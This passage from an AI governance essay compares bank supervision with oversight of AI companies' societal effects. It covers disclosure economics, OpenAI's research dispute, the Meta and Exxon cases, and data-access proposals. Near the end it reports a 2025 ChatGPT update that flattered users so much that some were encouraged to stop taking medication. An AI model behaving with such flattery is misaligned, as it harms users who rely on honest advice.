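Bank supervisors faced a similar problem. For decades, they mostly checked whether each bank was sound. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) argued that this could leave the whole system in danger. Crockett, who headed the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, called supervising individual banks "micro-prudential" and supervising the whole system "macro-prudential".

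Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of failing this year. If their troubles are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail together is almost zero. If they have all made the same loans, the chance could be close to 1%. An inspector who examined the banks one at a time would give them the same ratings in both cases.

Decisions that are sensible for each bank can also do harm together. In a recession, it is prudent for a bank to lend less. But if every bank does so, businesses fail, and more of the banks' existing loans go bad. Crockett also warned that standard measures of risk tend to show the least risk near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest.

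Supervisors couldn't solve the problem just by adding up each bank's figures. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) points out that such totals don't show how the risks are distributed or how the banks affect one another. Similarly, a regulator that added up five AI companies' reports wouldn't learn whether their assistants are all biased in the same direction.

The idea gained support before the 2008 financial crisis, but not enough. Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, welcomed the progress since Crockett's speech but said that analytical, institutional and political obstacles remained. After the crisis, a group of experts advising the European Commission concluded in the *de Larosière report* that EU supervisors had focused too much on individual firms and too little on the system. Many people had warned about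 worrying developments, but there was no mechanism for acting on their warnings.

The group proposed a new council, led by the European Central Bank (ECB), to watch the whole system. National supervisors would have to give it the information it needed and follow up on its warnings. The EU created it as the European Systemic Risk Board. According to a 2009 ECB speech, something like it was first suggested in the late 1990s, but it took more than a decade and a financial crisis to bring about.

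*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) argues that AI governance is now roughly where bank regulation was before 2008. Safety frameworks and tests of dangerous capabilities deal with one model or one release at a time. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards might also work on similar systems elsewhere before any company's review catches up. Mehta writes about the systems that AI companies run internally, but these frameworks leave the same gap for effects on employment and public opinion.

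AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents can act in the same way at the same time even if they run on different models, because they may respond to the same conditions by similar rules. For example, if thousands of companies' purchasing agents all stockpiled a part as soon as its price rose, they could cause the shortage that each was trying to avoid.

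The history of banking suggests that expecting one company to monitor the whole system is unreasonable. No bank could see the other banks' books, and none was responsible for protecting the economy. But bank supervisors already had legal access to each bank's accounts, and they could add up losses at different banks in money. Nobody has comparable access to AI companies' usage records, and trust, skill and political influence have no common unit.

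### When the company is where power gathers

Concentration of power creates a conflict of interest that the other effects don't, because an AI company may be the one that gains the power. A company with the first AGI could have a large lead over its rivals and unusual influence over governments that depended on it. If AI causes unemployment, by contrast, the company may lose a little along with everyone else.

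In the earlier calculation, the company's share of the loss is then negative. Suppose the concentration of power would cost society $10 billion but earn the company $500 million. A study with a 10% chance of preventing this would cost the company an average of $50 million in lost gains, plus the price of the research. Even if someone else paid for the study, the company would prefer that nobody did it, whereas a company that bore 1% of the loss would welcome it.

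The best data on this subject are also inside the companies, so the company being watched would be the main witness.

However, a company's leaders may sincerely fear concentrated power, including in their own hands. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which gives information about the company's own potential lead, without being legally required to. Most of a company's employees would also have no share in any power its executives gained, so some of them would have good reason to watch for such gains.

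These are real reasons for hope, but they are weakest for the greatest danger, which is the growth of the company's own power. Executives set the budget of any internal team that watches them, and they may honestly believe that power is safer with them than with a rival. They would then investigate their rivals' growing power much more eagerly than their own. An outside monitor therefore has reason to check for itself even if it thinks the executives are honest.

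### What would make a company investigate anyway?

Companies do more research than the simple calculation predicts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would bear much of the cost of mass unemployment, yet both have published large studies of how people use AI at work. Studies based on a company's own records probably cost much less than $50 million, and they also help the company understand its customers and influence policy. In the ten-year example, these side benefits would have to be worth about $47.5 million to change the company's decision.

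Liability could make a company bear more of the loss. People have sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, claiming that its products were addictive and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues treat such cases as early warnings about what companies should study. But a court needs a victim, a harm and evidence linking that harm to the company. Bengio and colleagues note that harm from AI is often hard to trace to a design choice, and that developers, app makers, businesses and users may all share responsibility. A graduate whom no firm hired, for example, can't tell which model led to her rejection. Liability can even discourage research, because a company that has measured a harm can't later claim that it didn't know about it.

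Tsoy finds similar results when the maker of a model, and not just the firms that use it, is liable for accidents. Moving a cost from one firm to another may therefore change little. Addressing society-wide effects would require making the industry pay for losses that now fall on outsiders.

AI companies benefit from a good reputation because businesses and governments won't give sensitive work to a supplier they distrust. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that, over the long term, this incentive could be stronger than the pressure to release quickly. The incentive works best when people can blame a failure on one product. A chatbot that insults a customer embarrasses its maker the same day, but a slow decline in trust might not damage any company's reputation.

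Studying these effects could also help a company recruit and keep skilled AI researchers, who are scarce and some of whom care how their employer affects society. If replacing a senior researcher costs $5 million, a $50 million research programme would pay for itself by persuading ten to stay. There is little evidence that this happens. Zoë Hitzig's move from OpenAI to the Anthropic Institute may be an example, but one move can't show how many researchers choose employers this way. Researchers worried mainly about weapons or runaway AI may also care little whether their company studies wages.

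Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This duty gives them good legal protection if they spend $50 million on a study worth $1 billion to the public. The duty doesn't force them to fund such a study, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, not people such as a clerk who lost her job.

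Expected regulation gives a company a more self-interested reason to do research. If a badly designed rule would cost it $1 billion, and good data would make that rule five percentage points less likely, the data are worth $50 million. Existing rules affect research more directly, as some developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market. A company might also avoid a study because it expects the results to bring regulation. Regulation therefore encourages research most reliably when it requires companies to do it.

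Another reason for a dominant company to investigate is that it is likely to bear more of the loss. It depends on the health of the whole economy, and the public will blame it for whatever AI does. It also can't expect a rival to pay for the research. The table shows what the $50 million study would be worth to companies with different shares of the loss.

| Company's share of the loss | Value if the loss is immediate | Value if the loss is ten years off, at 15% |
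|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $12 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $25 million |
| 25% | $250 million | $62 million |

The company needs a share of just over 5% for the study to pay if the loss is immediate, and about 20% if the loss is ten years off. But a dominant company may give less weight to distant losses, since Gormsen and Huber find that the gap between the discount rate and the cost of capital is larger at firms with little competition. It might also expect a rescue, because governments sometimes bail out firms they consider too important to fail.

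### When would these incentives be strong enough?

A company is most likely to investigate a harm when it comes soon, people can trace it to that company, and the company can study it cheaply with its own records. Emotional dependence on a chatbot comes close to meeting all these conditions. A parent can name the product, a lawyer can sue its maker, and the company has records of the conversations. A company with good lawyers and a reputation to protect should want to study this even if it cares only about profit.

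A decline in hiring meets almost none of these conditions, because the effect is spread across thousands of employers and the evidence is in other organisations' records. A dominant company might still investigate if it expected the loss soon. If it bore 10% of the loss and used a 15% discount rate, it would pay for the $50 million study only if the loss were less than about five years away. To investigate slower effects, the company would need a legal duty, a large side benefit or leaders who care about more than its finances.

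A company's dominance is least likely to motivate it to investigate concentration of power. A larger company might bear more of the damage to the economy, but it would also have more power to gain. Concern about reputation and recruitment could still lead it to investigate, as long as customers and researchers could go elsewhere. Those incentives would weaken if one company became so powerful that customers and researchers had no alternative, which is also when investigation would be most needed.

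## Why might a company not publish or act on what it finds?

A company that has paid for a study of its product's effect on jobs still has to decide what to do with the result. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a similar decision, that of a seller choosing whether to tell buyers what it knows about a product. The seller's choice depends largely on whether buyers know that it has information to disclose.

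### When silence reveals the bad news

Suppose an AI company has finished a study of how its product affects young workers. Everyone knows the study is finished, and could check the result if the company published it. The result is equally likely to be bad, middling or good. Once outsiders learn it, they will value the company's reputation at $0, $50 million or $100 million, respectively.

If the company says nothing, outsiders might start by assuming the average, 50. But a company with the good result would publish it to get 100. Outsiders would then infer from silence that the result is bad or middling, which is worth 25 on average, so a company with the middling result would also do better by publishing. Only a company with the bad result would then stay silent, so outsiders would value silence at 0 and the company would gain nothing by hiding the result.

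The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It works only if publishing costs nothing and outsiders can verify the result, agree on which results are good, and know that the company has studied the question. AI companies' research on society often fails to meet several of these conditions.

### When nobody knows whether the company looked

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an AI company has studied a particular effect. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers can keep bad news quiet, even when publishing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings, because outsiders don't know whether they have any news to report.

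In the example, suppose outsiders think there is a one-in-two chance that the company has done the study. If it hasn't, it has nothing to publish, and its result would be worth 50 on average. There is also a one-in-six chance (1/2 × 1/3) that it has done the study, found the bad result and kept quiet. Outsiders can't distinguish the two cases, so they value silence at the average:

(1/2 × 50 + 1/6 × 0) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 37.5

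A company with the middling result still publishes, because it gets 50 by publishing and only 37.5 by staying silent. A company with the bad result now stays silent, because it gets 37.5 instead of 0. One in four silent companies has a bad result it hasn't published.

The company gains less from hiding a bad result when outsiders are more confident that it has looked. If they think there is a 90% chance that it has, silence is worth only 12.5, and three in four silent companies are hiding the bad result. Outsiders who knew which studies a company had started could therefore press it to publish them.

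The option to hide bad news also makes research more attractive. A company that does the study can expect (100 + 50 + 37.5) / 3 = 62.5, while one that doesn't gets 37.5. If a law required companies to publish whatever they found, both would get 50 on average, and a company would gain nothing from doing the study. A duty to publish could therefore discourage research unless companies also had a duty to investigate.

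Outsiders know that OpenAI and Anthropic employ economists and hold usage records, so they can be fairly sure that both have studied jobs in general. They can be much less sure that either has checked whether customers who automate their help desks then lay off the staff. By Dye's reasoning, these companies would likely publish broad reports and withhold their most damaging specific findings.

### Good news for one audience, bad news for another

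The simple model also assumes that everyone wants the same result. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a Columbia Law School site, notes that a firm may want to tell investors one thing and regulators or unions another. For example, if an AI company found that its agents had replaced a third of the work in its customers' call centres, the news might delight investors and alarm unions.

That alone doesn't justify silence, since the company can still estimate which findings would help it on balance. But if it can't predict whose reaction will matter most and wants to avoid risk, it may prefer to say nothing.

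A company may also stay silent for more innocent reasons. Competitors could use a detailed finding about which industries are adopting AI fastest to decide where to send their sales staff. Economists call such information proprietary, and a company can have good reason to keep it secret even when it contains no bad news. Without seeing the finding, outsiders can't tell whether the company is protecting its business or its reputation.

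### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 the magazine WIRED reported allegations from anonymous sources that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. WIRED relied on four sources and on internal documents, according to DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025). The sources suggested that the company had grown more cautious about findings such as job losses and preferred to promote favourable ones, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

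Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, left in September 2025. He had helped write the company's study of how people use ChatGPT, and he now works at METR, according to its staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*. WIRED's sources said he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". They also said that at least one other member of the team had left. eWeek and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* link that person's departure to the dispute, but neither gives the person's own reasons.

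WIRED also saw a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was the leading company putting AI into the world, and not just a research institution.

This could be a promise to fix problems as well as describe them, but it could also become a reason to delay publishing. OpenAI can change how its chatbot talks to a distressed user, but it can't find jobs for graduates whom other firms don't hire. If researchers had to wait until the company had a remedy, they might never publish their findings on employment, which governments need most.

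OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, in 2024, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. That doesn't refute the allegation, because a team can publish more research while becoming more selective about publishing bad news. But the allegation is hard to assess, since neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI withheld.

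The team's place in the company gives some reason for concern. According to Gizmodo's summary of a WIRED article, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who became known for political damage control. An executive responsible for the company's relations with governments has an obvious interest in what its economists say about jobs. The reporting line doesn't show that Lehane has interfered with a study.

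### How caution can look like suppression

A company may have good scientific reasons to hold back a bad result. In the Stanford payroll study, adjusting for the share of graduates roughly halved the estimated decline in young workers' employment. If a company's economist had found the larger figure first, a careful manager might well have asked for several months of checks. To outsiders, and perhaps to the frustrated economist, the delay would have looked the same as an attempt to bury the result.

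It would help to know whether OpenAI checks good news as strictly as bad news. Around the time of the dispute, it reported that AI was saving workers 40 to 60 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates. If it accepted those estimates but required much stronger evidence of job losses, its publications would lean towards good news even if each was accurate. For example, if its economists finished ten equally sound studies, five favourable and five unfavourable, and the review passed all the favourable ones but only two of the others, five of the seven published studies would be favourable.

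Miles Brundage's account of leaving OpenAI in 2024 suggests how a company's research can go unpublished without anyone ordering it hidden. Meyer writes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Fortune, 2024) that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage's own account, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, is milder. He says the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some constraints reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's policies on them, but they had become too much for him.

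Meyer also recalls less subtle pressure, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. A researcher with less power than a board member might conclude, without being told, that publishing such criticism is risky.

### What OpenAI published next

In April 2026, four months after WIRED's article, OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report on which jobs AI might threaten. It sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person is still central to it, and whether lower prices would bring in enough new demand to keep people employed. The report classes 18% of the jobs, about 27 million, as at relatively high risk of automation in the short term, and a further 24% as jobs where employment may decline.

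A company determined to hide bad news wouldn't have published those figures, but a company can still make figures sound more or less alarming by how it words them. On its website, OpenAI describes what appears to be the same 24% as jobs that are "likely to reorganize", and adds that the categories do not predict how many jobs will disappear. Some of the press repeated the reassurance. Morningstar reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk and that the study pushed back against gloomier forecasts. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported that in the occupations at highest risk, AI could in theory handle 90% of tasks, but workers were using it for less than a quarter of that.

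That gap may mean that firms find AI less useful than tests suggest, or that most of the effect has not happened yet.

OpenAI has also begun to fund outside economists to study its data. The terms OpenAI (2026) published in June let researchers choose their own design and analysis, and the suggested topics include job displacement and the market power of large firms. But researchers must share interim findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication with it, to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are hard to object to, but the last is vague enough to cover anything from adding a helpful footnote to months of dispute over how findings are presented. The programme is too new to show how OpenAI will apply this requirement.

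### The teams that OpenAI disbanded

Someone inside the company must also have the time and standing to press for action on a finding. OpenAI has repeatedly reassigned or removed the people who pressed for action on its broadest questions.

When OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team in October 2024, it kept only the economists together. One member who left soon afterwards told colleagues that they no longer saw a place for themselves at OpenAI doing this kind of policy research. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do. That advice is not public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI followed it.

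Brundage arranged to pass some of the projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam that was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed this team too. OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reports that the company called this a routine reorganisation.

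Achiam announced in July that he too was leaving. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he gave no specific reason and said people could now pursue the same mission outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI had not said whether it would replace him. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his departure in August, along with those of the heads of ethics and safety systems.

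In less than two years, OpenAI closed the team responsible for readiness and the team that inherited some of its projects, and lost the person who had led the second team. These changes may be less significant than they look. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same period, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so commercial staff were leaving too. A team of seven may also have achieved little, and its members could continue the work elsewhere in the company. But a researcher with a worrying finding about AI's long-term effects on society would now find it harder to know whom to give it to.

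### Acting can cost more than finding out

A company that can easily afford a study may still refuse to act on the results. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a chatbot and spends $5 million to learn why some users become emotionally dependent on it. The researchers find a redesign that would halve the problem, but people would use the chatbot less and the company would lose 3% of its revenue. The redesign would cost the company $300 million every year, 60 times the price of the study.

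A company would probably damage its reputation most by publishing evidence of a harm without fixing it, because the public would learn about both the harm and the company's refusal to fix it. A company that decides not to act therefore has another reason not to publish. Anthropic faced a mild version of this conflict when Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that might weaken their autonomy. Anthropic published the finding, but acting on it would mean giving some answers that users like less.

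### Meta's research on teenagers

The best-known leak of this kind came from Facebook, now Meta. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* described the company's internal research on Instagram, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. It said that on 11 of the 12 issues in the research, including loneliness and sadness, more of the teenage girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it harmed. Some of the studies involved as few as 40 teenagers, and the researchers had asked them what they thought was causing their feelings, which is weak evidence of the real cause. These criticisms were fair, but nobody outside the company could assess them until the research leaked. Meta published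 two of the presentations, with its own notes, about two weeks after the *Journal* story.

The *Journal* also reported that Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts and found no improvement in teenagers' well-being. Meta introduced the option anyway, after executives argued that it would make the company look good. A visible change therefore doesn't always show that a company is acting on its evidence.

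Meta fits Dye's account quite well. The public didn't know which questions Meta's researchers had asked, so for years people could infer little from the company's silence about body image.

### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's researchers began modelling global warming in the 1970s and published many of their results in scientific journals. The main charge against the company is that its public statements cast doubt on what its own scientists had found. In 2000, for example, ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement about climate change titled "Unsettled Science".

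In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the company's projections from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, in line with independent scientists' projections. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew about global warming and misled the public.

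The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. Supran and his colleagues could compare Exxon's projections with measured temperatures, but no single measurement shows how much AI has changed employment or trust. An AI company's memo predicting mass unemployment by 2030 might turn out to be wrong, so it would not be proof that the company "knew" anything. Leaders of several AI companies also warn publicly about their own technology, whereas Exxon's leaders publicly questioned climate science. No leaked document is known to show an AI company withholding strong evidence of a society-wide harm.

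In one respect, AI companies could hide their findings more easily than Exxon could. University and government scientists could measure carbon dioxide and build their own climate models, so Exxon's silence alone could not have kept the public from learning about global warming. Outsiders have no substitute for the usage records of OpenAI or Anthropic. If either company found something alarming in them, it might be able to keep the public from learning about it by saying nothing, without having to spread doubt.

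### Why known cases can't show how common this is

The public learns that a company has suppressed a finding only if the finding gets out. If the public knows of two such cases, companies may have suppressed 100 findings, of which 2% leaked, or only four, of which half leaked. The number of known cases is therefore not enough to tell whether companies suppress findings routinely or almost never.

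Leaks are also unlikely to be typical of what companies find. An employee has to feel strongly enough to risk a career, which depends on the subject, the person and how well the law protects whistleblowers. A striking slide about teenage girls is much more likely to reach a newspaper than a dull table showing that fewer firms hired junior accountants.

Companies that publish the most may look more troubled than those that publish nothing, because outsiders can see every unwelcome result they release. Anthropic reported that the share of junior staff among its technical hires had fallen, which gave critics a figure to use against it. A competitor with a larger fall would have escaped that criticism if it had not reported it.

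### Unwelcome findings that companies did publish

AI companies have published some unflattering results about their products. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The trial randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot but let them decide how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. OpenAI could have cited that uncertainty as a reason not to publish, but it released the result itself, whereas the Instagram research on a similar subject became public through a leak.

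A company's forecasts call for more caution than its findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Nobody could verify the forecast when he made it, so Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning doesn't apply. A chief executive can make a dramatic forecast without doing any research and benefit from the attention long before anyone knows whether it was right.

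Critics therefore suspect that such warnings are a form of advertising. An employer who hears that Claude could replace half of its junior staff may want to buy Claude, and an investor may conclude that the market is enormous. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, instead accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. A new rule that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million.

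The charge applies to some rules more than others. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law, which largely spares the company's smallest competitors. Frightening forecasts also hurt the company, partly by provoking hostility from the White House and from workers who don't want to be replaced. Amodei may sincerely believe his warnings even if they also help Anthropic's sales.

Readers can judge a disclosure more easily by its contents than by guessing at the company's motives. A claim that AI will soon do most office work could also be used as advertising. A company gives better evidence that it will report bad news when it publishes results that would not help sell its product, such as a finding that heavy users of a chatbot tend to be lonelier, or Anthropic's estimate of how often Claude might distort someone's beliefs. The evidence is stronger if the company includes enough detail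 for others to find mistakes.

Even a sincere company may struggle to be believed. Brundage gave this as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI, since people often dismiss urgent claims about AI as hype when they come from the industry. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work. According to Meyer, he had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or make others doubt it.

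## Which arrangements could close the gaps?

Outsiders would have less need to trust a company's account of its effects on society if they had their own figures. The most direct way to get those figures is for a government to ask for them.

### What governments could ask AI companies for

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists information that governments could start requesting. A model host, the company whose computers run the model, can measure how much each industry and region uses it. The maker of an application can report what people use the application for, such as screening job applicants or therapy. Other items include how often AI systems use tools such as a web browser, how many accounts a company closes for misuse, and how many minutes a month a model is unavailable. Data on these outages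 could help to measure reliance, since an insurer that stops processing claims whenever a model goes down has come to depend on that model.

These figures would make governments less dependent on what companies choose to publish. A government could ask companies to provide them voluntarily, as the UK's Office for National Statistics does with payment companies, which send it aggregated data. It could also require companies to provide them. A 2017 law already lets the same office require data from businesses. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical.

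The main drawback for AI companies is the risk to trade secrets, since figures by industry and region could show competitors where to find customers. A more serious objection is that some of the figures would be unreliable. Stein and colleagues point out that a company required to report misuse gains a reason to detect less of it. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, in which case no host has figures to report.

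Under the Workforce Transparency Act, a bill in the US Senate, companies could choose to send the Labor Department anonymised totals on which tasks people use AI for, where, and how this changes over time, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that the department could go to court over data that a company knowingly misrepresented, but that agencies could not hold it against a company if it refused to take part. That would make refusing easy, because one of the main pressures on a company to disclose is the suspicion that its silence hides bad news.

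### Asking employers why jobs disappeared

Other proposals would collect data from employers. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The reports would be quarterly and would also cover hiring, and the department would publish the results, according to The Washington Times (2025). Senators Hawley and Warner introduced the bill in November 2025, and it went to a Senate committee (U.S. Congress, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025). House members introduced a version in June 2026. The Act had still not become law in early December, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

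The bill would fill a gap. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but federal statistics don't link that use to layoffs. However, employers may not give useful answers. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, and Giella reports that none cited it in the year after the change. But over the first eleven months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts for which employers cited AI, or 21% of all cuts. The two counts cover different layoffs, but employers may also give different reasons to different audiences. Investors may see job cuts attributed to AI as a sign of efficiency, while citing AI on a state form could prompt questions.

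Even an honest employer may not know how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a bank closes 20 branches, gives its customers an AI assistant and dismisses 200 tellers. One manager could reasonably say that AI caused none of the layoffs if the branches were losing money anyway, while another could say it caused all 200 if customers accepted the closures only because of the assistant. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills, also raises the question of whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

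Layoff reports would miss most of the change in the payroll records, which is that firms are hiring fewer young people. A New York bill is meant to capture this. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), firms with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, would have to estimate each year how many positions they left unfilled because of AI. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, and in late August its supporters were still calling on the governor to sign it. The fine for not reporting would be at most $500 a day, or $182,500 a year. That is negligible for a large bank but could equal several salaries at a firm of 51 people, which is also less likely to have anyone who can make the estimate.

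A government can ask employers only for facts and work out the causes itself. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, recommended this to a Senate subcommittee, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She would link firms' survey answers about AI to their records of hiring and wages, and add workers' occupations to the wage records. Employers would have to report one more item for each worker, but managers would not have to guess what their firms would have done without AI.

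### What researchers can demand under EU law

Governments tend to collect data for questions they already have, but outside researchers may think of others. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts. A national regulator must vet researchers and their project before they can get internal data, such as which posts each user saw. The European Commission (2025) requires applicants to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and ask only for data they need.

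The vetted route has been slow since it opened in October 2025. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had not yet received any data, as Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The process can take up to 175 working days, or close to nine months, according to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, so an AI company could replace a model before researchers received any data about it. Platforms decide who gets access on the public route, and the Weizenbaum Institute found that some platforms stalled requests or supplied poor data. Bruns, summarising a conference talk, reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

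Researchers also can't request data they don't know exists. Platforms must therefore publish catalogues of their internal data, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. But platforms still extract the data themselves, so researchers have to check it against other sources, such as court documents and public ad registers.

The law now covers one AI chatbot, ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, and that breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

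It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that in many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web. They think ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled the point. Researchers could probably study ChatGPT's answer when a voter asks for the latest news about a policy, but they might not be able to when she asks it to explain the policy and it answers from memory.

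The public route will probably be of little use for studying a chatbot, because conversations are private. The vetted route could be very useful for studying beliefs, since the risks that researchers may investigate include effects on elections and mental well-being. The invented case of the slightly biased assistant would fit well. But the Commission's list of risks doesn't mention employment, so it would be much harder to get a study of hiring approved. Vetted researchers have at least begun to study AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using its access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

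### Research without the company's permission

Researchers can avoid the wait by collecting data from volunteers. One team offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations, and gathered about a million for a dataset called WildChat. But people who know they are being recorded may not ask about their health or marriage, so such data are weakest on the most personal uses.

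Companies can also stop this kind of work. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed software that copied the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the software broke its privacy rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules for disclosing what they find.

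Such a promise would cost a company little money. The main objection is that someone trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model could claim to be a researcher. This is a serious problem for tests of weapons knowledge but a small one for most research on society. A researcher who asks a chatbot 10,000 questions about tax policy to see which way it leans isn't learning anything dangerous, so a company could safely protect that kind of study first.

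### Finding patterns in single complaints

The people affected by AI are another source of data. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a process in which people report specific experiences with one named AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and a pattern that meets a set condition leads to action. The administrator could be the AI company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Incident databases, by contrast, mostly collect news stories about many systems.

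OpenAI has already relied on an informal version of this. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, to the point that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But the problem affected nearly everyone, and the examples were entertaining. Posts about a fault that harmed only a few people and was dull to read about would have been much less likely to spread.

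One of the paper's examples is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the algorithm is biased, but many complaints together might show it. Suppose a non-profit receives 200 complaints, 38 of them from a group that makes up 10% of applicants. If everyone were equally likely to complain, it would expect

200 × 0.10 = 20 complaints from the group

with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 4.2

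The actual number is more than four standard deviations higher, which would almost never happen by chance. However, the group may simply be readier to complain, perhaps because a local charity has told its members about the scheme. If they are twice as likely to complain as other applicants, the expected number is

200 × (0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90) ≈ 36

and 38 is unremarkable. The complaints therefore give the non-profit a good reason to ask for the bank's records, but they don't prove discrimination.

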